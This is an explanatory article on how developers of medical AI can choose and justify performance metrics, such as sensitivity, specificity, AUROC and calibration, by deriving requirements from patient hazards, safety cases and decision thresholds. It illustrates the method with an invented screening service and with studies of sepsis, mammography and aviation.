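# Choosing and justifying performance metrics for medical AI so that patients are safe

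## What the metrics measure and where they enter a clinical model

A clinical prediction model takes data about a patient, such as a scan, blood results or a medical history, and estimates the risk that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Developers build many such models with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. They then judge the model by performance metrics, which are numbers that summarise how its output compares with what turned out to be true. Metrics such as sensitivity, accuracy and the area under a curve weight errors differently. A model can look excellent on one metric while missing most of the sick, or look excellent on another because it finds nearly all of them, even if it also falsely alarms thousands of healthy people. The choice of metric therefore influences which patients bear the errors.

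NHS Digital, which ran information technology for England's health service until early 2023, told manufacturers to "justify why a specific metric has been selected for clinical and patient safety" (*Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, 2023). It gave the example of balancing sensitivity against specificity, for which it saw no single best answer.

Such justifications are rare in the research literature. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, examined 46 papers on surgical AI from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, the leading conference on medical image computing. Only 30% of the papers properly justified their metrics, and in 20% the only reason given was the metrics' popularity. In 80% the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had considered clinical relevance. A simpler check of 89 papers from the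 2025 meeting had largely the same results. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, asked the organisers of 138 biomedical image-analysis competitions why they chose their metrics, and in 24% of the competitions the choice was based on common practice. These figures are weak evidence about how manufacturers choose metrics, because they come from conference papers and competitions rather than products used in hospitals.

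Researchers who choose a metric out of habit often have better reasons too. *Abnormality prediction and forecasting of laboratory values from electrocardiogram signals* (2025) uses AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, as its primary metric because it is "the most widely used ranking-based measure". The paper adds that AUROC needs no decision threshold and that recent research supports it over a common rival. These are reasonable statistical reasons, but none of them concerns what happens to a patient whose abnormal result the model misses.

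### Counting errors in an invented service

Suppose an invented service assesses 20,000 patients a year, of whom 2%, or 400 people, have the disease it looks for. Its model flags some patients for further tests and leaves the rest alone. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, which produces these counts over a year:

| Invented service, one year | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
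| Flagged | 360 found | 1,960 false alarms | 2,320 |
| Not flagged | 40 missed | 17,640 correctly left alone | 17,680 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

Statisticians call the found cases true positives, the false alarms false positives, the missed cases false negatives, and the patients correctly left alone true negatives. Each basic metric is a fraction calculated from these counts. The last column of the table below gives each metric's value for a rule that flags nobody.

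| Metric | Definition | Calculation | Invented model | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of patients with the disease whom the model flags | 360 / 400 | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the disease whom the model leaves unflagged | 17,640 / 19,600 | 90% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision | Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 360 / 2,320 | 15.5% | undefined |
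| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged patients who do not have the disease | 17,640 / 17,680 | 99.8% | 98% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly | 18,000 / 20,000 | 90% | 98% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity | 720 / (720 + 1,960 + 40) | 0.26 | 0 |

Flagging nobody scores eight percentage points higher on accuracy than the model, but it misses all 400 patients. This problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) point out in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that the same rule reaches 99% accuracy at a prevalence of 1%. Accuracy was nonetheless the most common metric in the surgical papers from 2023.

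F1 avoids that trap because a model with no true positives scores zero, but its formula leaves out true negatives. F1 would be the same whether the invented service correctly identified 17,640 healthy patients or only 1,000. It also depends on which outcome the developer labels as positive. If "no disease" becomes the positive label, the same model's F1 rises from 0.26 to 0.95.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures against two criteria in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The first was whether the measure is proper, meaning that incorrect probabilities cannot score better on average than the correct ones. The second was whether it either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both. The conclusions are unchanged in the journal version,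 *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse because both have the 360 detected cases as the numerator. The denominator is all patients with the disease for sensitivity and all flagged patients for PPV. When the model runs, the clinician can see who has been flagged, but nobody can identify everyone who has the disease. In the invented service, a clinician who follows up a flag will find the disease about one time in six.

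That low PPV comes mostly from the rarity of the disease. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a real model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. They flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. This flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without. The specificity was only 64%, much worse than the invented model's, but the PPV was 72% because almost half of the women had cancer. A PPV from one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the PPV at another where the disease is more or less common.

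The rate of missed cases also needs to be distinguished from their number. The invented model misses 10% of the patients with the disease, or 40 people a year. If the service doubled to 40,000 patients with the same prevalence, the model would miss 80, but its sensitivity would stay at 90%. A hospital that wants to limit harm therefore has to track the number as well as the rate. NPV has a different denominator, which is all the patients the model leaves unflagged. The 40 missed patients are one in 442 of these, so the model can miss a tenth of the patients with the disease and still have an NPV of 99.8%.

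Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a "case". A developer can compute it over voxels (the small volume elements of a scan), lesions or patients. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues give an example of a scan where voxel-level sensitivity is nearly perfect although the algorithm misses whole lesions, which can happen when one large lesion contains most of the diseased voxels. High voxel-level sensitivity therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm will detect a patient's small tumour.

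### Ranking and calibration

Each number in the tables above applies at one decision threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the model flags a patient. Some metrics assess the predicted risks before anyone sets a threshold.

The best-known ranking metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks every patient with the condition above every patient without it.

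The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is found by plotting PPV against sensitivity. AUPRC depends on prevalence because PPV does. A model that scored patients at random would have an AUPRC of about 0.02 in the invented service and about 0.49 among the women in the ADNEX study, while its AUROC would be 0.5 in both. AUPRC does not directly use true negatives. Van Calster and colleagues consider this a serious defect in medicine, where sparing a healthy person an intervention has value.

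Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the event occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 in the 894 women, but 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would reach a 10% threshold.

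Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC against the common criticism that it misleads when a disease is rare. But they say no AUROC value is high enough to show that a model is useful, so they recommend reporting it with a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs detected cases against false alarms. Researchers often report less than this. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* (2026), a scoping review, found that researchers reported AUROC more often than any other metric, with values from about 0.81 to 0.99 for many of the models. They reported sensitivity at stated thresholds, predictive values and false-alert rates inconsistently. Without those figures, a hospital cannot work out how many patients with sepsis a model would miss or how many alarms its staff would face.

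### Four places where a metric enters

Developers use metrics at four points: the training loss, the choice between candidate models, the decision threshold and the acceptance criterion.

The training loss is the quantity that the learning algorithm reduces as it adjusts the model. For models that predict a risk, it is commonly log loss, also called cross-entropy. For each patient, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient with the disease whom the model gave a 1% risk adds 4.6 to the total, as does a healthy patient whom it gave a 99% risk. Unless the developers weight the errors, a confident miss therefore adds as much to the loss as an equally confident false alarm. Log loss is still a good choice for training because it is proper in the sense above and changes smoothly as the model changes, which most training methods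 need. Sensitivity, by contrast, jumps whenever the predicted risk of a patient with the disease crosses the threshold.

Training usually produces many candidate models, because developers try different settings and save the model after each epoch (one pass through the training data). They then choose among them using a separate validation set. The metric for this choice need not be smooth, so it could reflect the clinical task. However, common software automatically computes the training loss on the validation set, so that loss becomes the selection metric by default.

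Delahunt, Mehanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond validation loss*, tested how much performance this default can lose. They trained a model for 40 epochs to recognise twin pregnancies from ultrasound sweeps made without a trained sonographer, a task for which the project required a specificity of at least 90%. Validation loss was best at epoch 22, but sensitivity at 90% specificity kept rising until epoch 29, and the area under the part of the ROC curve with specificity above 90% rose until epoch 39. In plots, the model's scores for twin and single pregnancies were also further apart in the later epochs. The detailed results come from one of five splits of the data, though the other four behaved similarly. The comparison used the same validation data that would be used to choose the epoch, so the gain in new patients may be smaller.

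The decision threshold turns a predicted risk into a flag. Many programs set it at 0.5 by default. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues built models of ovarian cancer risk and tested them on 674 women, 140 of whom had a malignant tumour. At 0.5, an ordinary logistic regression had a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 31%, so it missed about 97 of the 140. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.192, the prevalence of malignant tumours in the training data, sensitivity rose to roughly 70% and specificity fell to somewhat under 80%. Changing the threshold did not change the model or its AUROC. The researchers argue that the threshold should follow from clinical considerations. Neither the default of 0.5 nor the prevalence is a clinical reason for choosing a threshold.

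An acceptance criterion is the result that a model must reach before its makers or a hospital will use it. In work that preceded the NHS guidance, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) interviewed two manufacturers about their acceptance criteria for *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. One made a model that reads mammograms, and checked recall rate, cancer detection rate, sensitivity and specificity at each site. The other made a model that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care, and required an AUROC above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as death. The AUROC requirement does not limit missed cases at any particular threshold, and a model could meet the false-negative requirement by flagging everyone.

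It can be sensible to use different metrics at different points in a clinical model. *Prognostic value of admission ROTEM in trauma* (2025) used a blood-clotting test to predict death within 30 days of injury. It compared several learning algorithms, each with its own training objective. It used AUROC as the primary metric, also reported AUPRC because fewer patients died than survived, and set every model's threshold to reach 90% sensitivity. The paper stated these choices and gave reasons for them.

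Developers can follow what looks like ordinary practice at each step and still never decide how many missed cases are acceptable. Those building the invented service might train with log loss, keep the candidate with the highest AUROC, leave the threshold at 0.5 and accept any model with an accuracy above 95%. A model that flags nobody would meet that accuracy requirement, though it would miss all 400 patients with the disease. The manufacturer of the unplanned-care model told Laher and colleagues that developers should spell out what optimising for a given metric will do, since people often assume that related metrics are similar.

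### Hazard, safety requirement and safety case

Safety engineers begin with the patient and reach the metric later. Three of their terms recur in what follows.

A hazard is a state of the care system that could lead to patient harm. In the invented service, one hazard is that a patient with the disease goes home without further tests because staff read the absence of a flag as an all-clear. Both the model's error and the way staff use its output contribute to that state. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in the resuscitation of sepsis patients as part of its assessment of the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis.

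A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system or model must do to keep a hazard's risk acceptable. Delahunt and colleagues describe a case from field trials of a device that detects the parasitic worm *Loa loa* by its movement in fresh blood. The device is meant for drug campaigns that test people first and withhold the drug from those infected, because the drug can seriously harm people who carry many worms. If the blood clots before the device films it, the worms cannot move and the device finds none. The hazard is that an infected person may then test negative and be cleared for the drug. The developers responded by requiring a software module that labels each patient's sample as clotted or not. To make this requirement fully testable, they would also have to state how many clotted samples the module may miss. In the invented service, the corresponding requirement could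 be a minimum sensitivity, such as flagging at least 90% of the patients who have the disease.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The maker of the mammogram model was preparing one for breast screening, as required by DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for manufacturers of health software. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out how to build such an argument for a machine-learning component, and the NHS guidance adapts this method to healthcare. A test result, such as finding 360 of 400 cases, is evidence within a safety case. The manufacturer still has to connect that result to the hazard and explain why sensitivity, at that level, is the right requirement. Laher and colleagues found this link missing at both manufacturers,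 which judged safety mostly by whether their metrics were acceptable and did not explicitly derive the model's requirements from those of the wider care system.

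## Deriving a model requirement from a hazard to patients

The maker of the mammogram model told Laher and colleagues that it was difficult to separate better performance from better safety. Safety engineers separate the two by first mapping how patients move through the service, looking for hazards with the clinicians who work there, and following each model error through the checks that might catch it. They then write down in clinical terms how much uncaught error is acceptable before choosing a metric and a value for it.

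### Looking for hazards

The map of the pathway shows who does what, in what order and with what information. *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021) maps the pathway for a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A doctor proposes a dose, sees the model's recommendation and makes the final decision, and then a nurse gives the drug. Because the doctor proposes a dose before seeing the recommendation, researchers can later measure how much the model changes doctors' decisions. In the invented service's simpler pathway, the model's flag appears in the patient's record, a clinician decides whether to order follow-up tests, and most unflagged patients go home.

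The team then takes each step of the map and asks how it could go wrong, using a short list of guidewords as prompts. Jia and colleagues used SHARD, a method for systems through which information flows. Its guidewords are omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. Applied to the flag in the invented service, they could produce this:

| Guideword | What goes wrong | Possible harm | What might catch it |
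|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The model does not flag a patient with the disease | Treatment starts late | A clinician who orders tests because of the symptoms |
| Commission | The model flags a patient without the disease | Needless tests and their complications | The follow-up test, once the patient has had it |
| Early | The model runs before all results are in | A wrong prediction in either direction | Software that waits for complete data |
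| Late | The flag appears after the patient has gone home | The same as for a missed case | A daily list of unread flags |
| Incorrect | The flag lands in another patient's record | One patient missed, another alarmed | An identity check before the follow-up test |

Sensitivity and specificity address the first two rows. Testing the model on stored, complete records will never reveal a late or misfiled flag, so those hazards need requirements on the software and staff around the model.

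SHARD is a variant of HAZOP, which engineers first used on chemical flows in process plants. Both are among the six techniques that NHS Digital lists in *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. Two more, HazID and the structured what-if technique, also use guidewords. Teams use preliminary hazard analysis to look for broad hazards early in a project, and the functional resonance analysis method to model how people and technology interact. NHS Digital expects some teams to need more than one technique.

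It also warns that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to find the right hazards in time without clinicians. Clinicians should describe the pathway, help set the model's requirements, judge whether the data suit the clinical purpose and check the result in practice. Laher and colleagues found that clinicians' time can be hard to get. Jia and colleagues managed with a team of two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and one intensive care consultant.

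Some of what clinicians ask for does not belong in a performance metric. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends interviews and simulations, and gives the example of an infusion pump that sets its own doses. Clinicians might ask for a manual override, alerts that do not overload them, and training to take over when the pump fails. NHS Digital calls properties such as trust "soft constraints" and advises teams to set criteria for them early, even though the criteria may be largely qualitative.

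Guidewords are weaker at finding hazards in how a clinician interprets a model's output. For that reason, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, preferred System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). STPA treats the clinician and the software as controllers that act on the patient's care and receive feedback from it. The analyst looks for ways that taking, omitting or mistiming an action could be unsafe, and then asks why each might happen. Their hazards include automation bias, in which a clinician relies too heavily on the system, and its opposite, algorithm aversion. One resulting constraint is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. This can't be tested as written, and they turn such constraints into guidelines for the user interface. They excluded algorithmic failures from the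 analysis, so it could not produce a minimum sensitivity. It is more useful for questioning the human checks that a minimum sensitivity depends on.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* that teams building machine-learning products rarely adopt hazard analysis because it takes time and depends on experienced specialists. They propose having large language models do part of an STPA under human oversight. Safety work in general is less optional in England, where clinical safety standards are mandatory for manufacturers of health software and the organisations that use it, as NHS England's *Digital clinical safety* explains.

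### From a model error to a clinical limit

A model error harms nobody if a later step corrects it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines a safety-related failure as a wrong model output that can lead to an unsafe action because later processing does not compensate for it well enough. Burton had software checks in mind, but the same reasoning applies to people. For each error, the team asks who could notice it, with what information and how soon. In the invented service, a clinician might order the follow-up test anyway because the symptoms are worrying. The patient might also come back when the symptoms get worse, but that should count as correcting the error only if treatment still works as well by then.

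The team can now state a limit without naming a metric. For the invented service, it could be "No more than four patients a year who have the disease shall go without timely follow-up tests because the model did not flag them." The number four is invented, and a real one would need a source. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing it on the performance of an existing system, published standards, or the judgement of people who know the setting well, including its law and ethics. They add that the limit also depends on the clinical pathway. In cancer screening, for example, it depends on how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the model's output.

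Burton recommends writing such requirements as guarantees that hold under stated assumptions. The limit of four uncaught cases might rest on the assumption that clinicians catch half of the model's misses. If they catch fewer, a model that meets its requirement can still leave the service unsafe.

### The first two stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, follows the same order. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, the first two of which produce the model's requirements.

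Stage 1 starts from the safety requirements of the whole system, together with descriptions of the system, its environment and the component. The team uses these to work out which part of the risk the component has to control. The requirement at this stage does not depend on any metric or type of model. AMLAS assumes that the system's requirements are right, and the safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption.

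In Stage 2, the team translates the component's requirement into model requirements that developers can train and test against. These must cover performance and robustness, which means that performance holds up when conditions vary. The team then validates the translation. Domain experts can review it, or engineers can simulate a system whose model meets the requirements and see what happens.

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. A missed sign could cause a collision, so they start with how many misses are acceptable per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs on 1,000 miles of road gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The car's camera takes many frames of each sign, so the software has several chances to recognise it, but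 the car also needs enough distance to brake comfortably. They therefore require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. A car that brakes for a sign that is not there may be hit from behind, so the probability of a false detection must also be below 1% per frame. If the detector puts a sign in the wrong place, the sign may seem to apply to the wrong road, so the detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

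In stage 2 they combine all three limits into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one type of object, and mean average precision is the mean of these areas over types. A detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps the true box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

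A score of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets any of the three limits. A detector that finds 92% of the signs, never finds the rest, and makes no false detections has an average precision of 0.92, which passes, but it misses 8% of the signs when the limit is 5%. On a test set of 1,000 frames with a stop sign and 1,000 without, a detector that finds every sign but also reports one in 2% of the empty frames still scores above 0.90, although the limit for false detections is 1%. The third limit is in metres on the road, whereas overlap is a ratio of areas in the image, so a box can fit the sign well while the software misjudges how far away the sign is.

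Paterson and colleagues accept that the developer must justify the value of 0.90 by showing that it satisfies all three limits. For position, they say the developer should calculate distances from the video images and show that an overlap too poor for the score also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. This appears to be the wrong way round, because safety depends on showing that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out of position also fails on overlap. They also write that a single threshold can rarely define safe performance, and their example supports this. A developer could avoid the difficulty by keeping the three limits and testing each one separately.

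For robustness, they require the same score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, sign damage and obstruction. The medical equivalent would include the scanner's type and settings. Hawkins and colleagues say a cancer-screening team must define these because performance may differ between them.

### A minimum sensitivity for the invented service

The clinical limit for the invented service was four uncaught cases a year. If clinicians catch half of the patients whom the model misses, the model may miss eight. Eight out of 400 is 2%, so the minimum sensitivity is 98%. In general, for a limit of U uncaught cases among N patients with the disease, when downstream checks catch a share c of the model's misses:

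minimum sensitivity = 1 − U / (N × (1 − c))

The share c is usually the least certain number in the formula. The table shows how the requirement changes with c, and what happens if the hospital buys a model with 98% sensitivity and the check turns out better or worse than assumed.

| Share of misses caught downstream | Misses allowed per year | Minimum sensitivity | Uncaught cases per year at 98% sensitivity |
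|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 90% | 0.8 |
| 75% | 16 | 96% | 2 |
| 50% | 8 | 98% | 4 |
| 25% | 5 | 98.75% | 6 |
| None | 4 | 99% | 8 |

The invented model's actual sensitivity is 90%, so it would be acceptable only if clinicians caught at least nine in ten of the patients it misses. If they catch half, 20 patients a year are still missed, which is five times the limit.

Clinicians' checks are probably weaker than a first estimate would suggest. The patients the model misses are probably harder than average for clinicians to recognise too, so a hospital that measures how often its clinicians detect the disease in all patients will tend to overestimate c. Automation bias also weakens the check, since a clinician who sees no flag may look less carefully. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to allow for this bias when they decide how much of the risk the model must control. The most relevant measurement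 would be how often clinicians who can see the model's output catch the cases it missed. Without that measurement, it would be prudent to assume a low c and accept the stricter requirement.

The manufacturer alone cannot keep the check working, because the clinicians work for the hospital. NHS Digital wants the manufacturer and the hospital to agree who integrates the model safely, who monitors it and who manages changes to it.

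The limit of four is also ambiguous, because it could apply to the yearly average or to nearly every year. With a sensitivity of exactly 98% and a check that catches exactly half of the misses, the service would average four uncaught cases a year. If the misses occur independently, it would have five or more in about 37% of years. To stay at or below four in 95% of years, a hospital would need an average of about two, which requires a sensitivity of about 99%. The requirement should state which limit it sets and how many patients with the disease it assumes. If 500 patients had the disease instead of 400, a sensitivity of 98% would allow ten misses and five uncaught cases.

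Which patients the model misses matters as well as how many. Burton suggests that requirements limit the distribution of errors as well as their average rate, for example by requiring that errors be spread equally across classes of input. Suppose that 40 of the 400 patients have a rare variant of the disease and that all eight misses are among them. Overall sensitivity is 98%, but for patients with the variant it is 80%. NHS Digital also warns that high performance is not safe performance. If the data contain too few examples of a rare condition, a high overall figure is unlikely to hold for that condition. NHS Digital expects most products to need several metrics, which for the invented service could include a separate minimum sensitivity for the variant.

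Proving that a model reaches 98% is a separate problem, and it is difficult with only 400 cases a year. Some statisticians also object to such fixed minimums because they leave undecided how many false alarms are acceptable to detect the last few cases.

### A limit on false alarms

A model could meet the minimum sensitivity by flagging everyone, so the team also has to derive a limit on false alarms from the hazards they create. Needless follow-up tests can injure healthy patients and delay tests for people who need them.

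Suppose the hospital can carry out 1,400 follow-up tests a year. If it keeps 400 for patients with the disease, 1,000 remain for false alarms. There are 19,600 patients without the disease, so specificity must be at least 94.9%. Suppose also that the test is a biopsy which seriously injures one patient in 200, and that the hospital will accept no more than four such injuries a year among people without the disease. That allows only 800 false alarms. The stricter limit applies, so the minimum specificity rises to 95.9%. The invented model, with a specificity of 90%, produces 1,960 false alarms a year, which would exceed the hospital's capacity and cause about ten serious injuries.

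The capacity limit depends on local conditions. A second hospital with twice as many biopsy appointments would have the capacity to handle more false alarms, but the injuries would be just as serious there. *Does this product perform in line with the manufacturer's claims*, a guide for NHS buyers, similarly links the balance between sensitivity and specificity to the health consequences and costs of missed diagnoses and overdiagnosis.

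The service now requires a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of about 96%, and there may be no threshold at which the model meets both. AMLAS is iterative so that a team can return to the data, the model or the requirement when a requirement is not met. The hospital could strengthen the downstream check, choose a safer follow-up test or add appointments, each of which would change the calculation behind the requirements, but it should not relax a limit just because the model fails it.

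### A derivation from aviation

Aviation has a more formal starting point, because its regulators' guidance sets the tolerable probability of a failure according to its severity. For a "minor" failure, the limit is one per 1,000 flight hours. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, shows how to derive a requirement for a neural network from such a target.

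The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A fault tree, which breaks a failure down into the component failures that could cause it, assigns part of the tolerated risk to the sign detector. The detector's failures to confirm a sign must therefore occur in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. A failure therefore takes seven or more misses. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure follows from the binomial distribution:

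P(failure) = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting the result equal to 0.0002 gives a p of about 0.124. Pai chose a limit of 0.1, which leaves a margin because it lowers the probability of failure to about 0.00005. The network must therefore achieve a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

A recall of 90% per image can satisfy a system target of 99.98% only because the network processes 12 images of each sign, and the calculation assumes that its misses are independent. Pai concedes that they are not. Successive images of a sign are much alike, so a network that misses a dirty sign in one image will tend to miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing 10% of the signs, 500 times the target rate. Pai argues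 that independence is assumed only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated images. That is reasonable if they test the complete detector against the target of 2 misses in 10,000 signs, because a recall of 90% per image would not by itself show that the detector meets it.

The calculation would have to change for medicine. A patient often has a single scan, so there may be no further images to make up for a miss. The second look usually comes from a clinician, so the calculation would need the probability that the clinician catches a case the model has missed, the share c above. Pai leaves out false positives and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. The example also assumes that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, but many diseases resemble other conditions. Finally, the calculation assumes a constant miss probability, which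 requires a stable mix of inputs. Hospitals' patients and equipment change, so NHS Digital asks manufacturers to give the model a separate safety requirement for data drift, the gap that can open between training data and live data.

### Hazards that no accuracy figure expresses

Treatment recommendations are harder to score than the invented service's predictions, which are either right or wrong. Two studies of sepsis show how hazard analysis can help with such recommendations. Both concern reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from records of past treatment which sequences of actions earn the most reward. In these studies, survival earns a large reward. The models recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

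Jia and colleagues applied the SHARD guidewords to the vasopressor and found six hazards: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, a wrong dose, a delay, and a sudden change between two consecutive doses. They focused on the sudden change, which can send blood pressure dangerously low or high. Working backwards through the workflow, they listed 19 possible causes, including a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation, and a doctor who accepts an abrupt recommendation because of automation bias. Five of the causes were in the model's design and training, such as an unsuitable cost function (training loss).

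The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". The team measured this by counting the patients who had at least one jump of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Among 2,160 test patients, the clinicians' records contained such a jump for 3%, and the original model would have recommended one for 35%. After the researchers gave the model the relative change from the previous dose as an input and added a penalty for large jumps to the cost function, the model's share fell to 8%.

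They considered the requirement met, which seems generous because the new figure is still nearly three times the clinicians' and the team had not decided in advance how close the two had to be. But the analysis exposed a serious fault in a published model and led directly to a way of reducing it.

Festor and colleagues examined overdosing and underdosing by the AI Clinician. With expert clinicians they defined four unsafe decisions and counted how often the doctors in a large intensive care database had made them:

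| Patient's state | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% of 29,089 records |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% of 118,869 records |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% of 661 records |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and much accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% of 9,409 records |

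They retrained the model after subtracting 30 points, a penalty chosen by trial and error, from the reward wherever a recorded decision matched one of these descriptions. Across 984,269 records, doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original model recommended 20,079 and the retrained model 18,929, which is 12% fewer than the doctors made. The model's estimated value, a prediction of the reward its policy would earn, fell from 99.5 to 90, though some fall was likely because the new reward includes penalties.

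The improvement is modest, and the counts come from the model's training data. The labels are also uncertain. Doctors made a supposedly unsafe decision more than half the time, so some of those decisions were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them, and that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure on purpose, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages. They did not assess whether patients fared better after the decisions labelled safe. Neither study tested its model on patients under treatment.

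Accuracy would have revealed none of these hazards, because it requires a correct answer for each case and nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. If the metric were agreement with the doctors' decisions, a model that copied them perfectly would score 100% and repeat all 21,489 unsafe decisions. Agreement also scores each dose separately, so it doesn't measure sudden jumps from one dose to the next. If a model matches the doctor on 19 of a patient's 20 doses and recommends an extreme jump on the other, its agreement is 95%, even though that jump could cause a stroke.

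Diagnosis raises a similar problem when a system reaches its answer in several steps. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) recommends that evaluations report, alongside diagnostic accuracy, how often a system makes a potentially unsafe decision on the way to an acceptable final diagnosis. Clinicians disagree about which decisions are harmful. In the paper's audit, senior physicians settled the widest disagreements, and the researchers interpret any safety rate relative to a stated standard of harm.

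## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

The hypothetical service's requirements, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of about 96%, don't specify how many needless tests the hospital should accept to find one more patient with the disease. Decision analysts start with that number and use it to calculate the decision threshold.

### From harms and benefits to a threshold

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment is the better choice. Their model, as *The threshold model revisited* sets it out, gives each of four outcomes a utility, which is a number for how good that outcome is:

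| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U₁ | U₂ |
| Do not treat | U₃ | U₄ |

If the probability of disease is p, the expected utility of treating is p × U₁ + (1 − p) × U₂, and that of not treating is p × U₃ + (1 − p) × U₄. Treating is better when the first sum is larger, which rearranges to:

p / (1 − p) > (U₄ − U₂) / (U₁ − U₃)

The left side is the odds of disease. On the right, U₄ − U₂ is the harm of treating someone who does not need it (H), and U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of treating someone who does (B). A doctor should therefore treat when the odds of disease exceed H / B, which is the same as a probability of disease above t = H / (H + B). Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for machine-learning models in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*.

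Sometimes H and B come directly from trial results. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side-effect in 1% of people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, treating 100 people who would otherwise have a heart attack prevents ten heart attacks and causes one side-effect, so B is 9. Treating 100 people who would not have a heart attack causes one side-effect and has no benefit, so H is 1. H / B is therefore 1/9, which gives a threshold of 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would be 5%.

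Missing a case means losing the benefit of treating it, so B is also the harm of a miss. The harm ratio is therefore B / H, or (1 − t) / t. A clinician who acts at a risk of 10% considers one missed case as bad as nine false alarms. At the common software default of 50%, the ratio is 1, so a missed cancer counts as no worse than a needless test.

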